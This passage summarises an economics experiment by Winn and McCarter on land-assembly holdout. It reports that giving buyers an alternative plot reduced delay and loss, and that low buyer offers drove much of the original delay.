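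Giving the buyer an alternative site avoids many of these problems, and an owner who truly values her land more than the buyer does can still keep it. When Winn and McCarter added a less valuable alternative plot, delay fell by 35.7%, almost every buyer completed a site, and the loss shrank to 11.5% of the available gain. They also found that low offers from buyers, rather than sellers holding out, caused much of the original delay.
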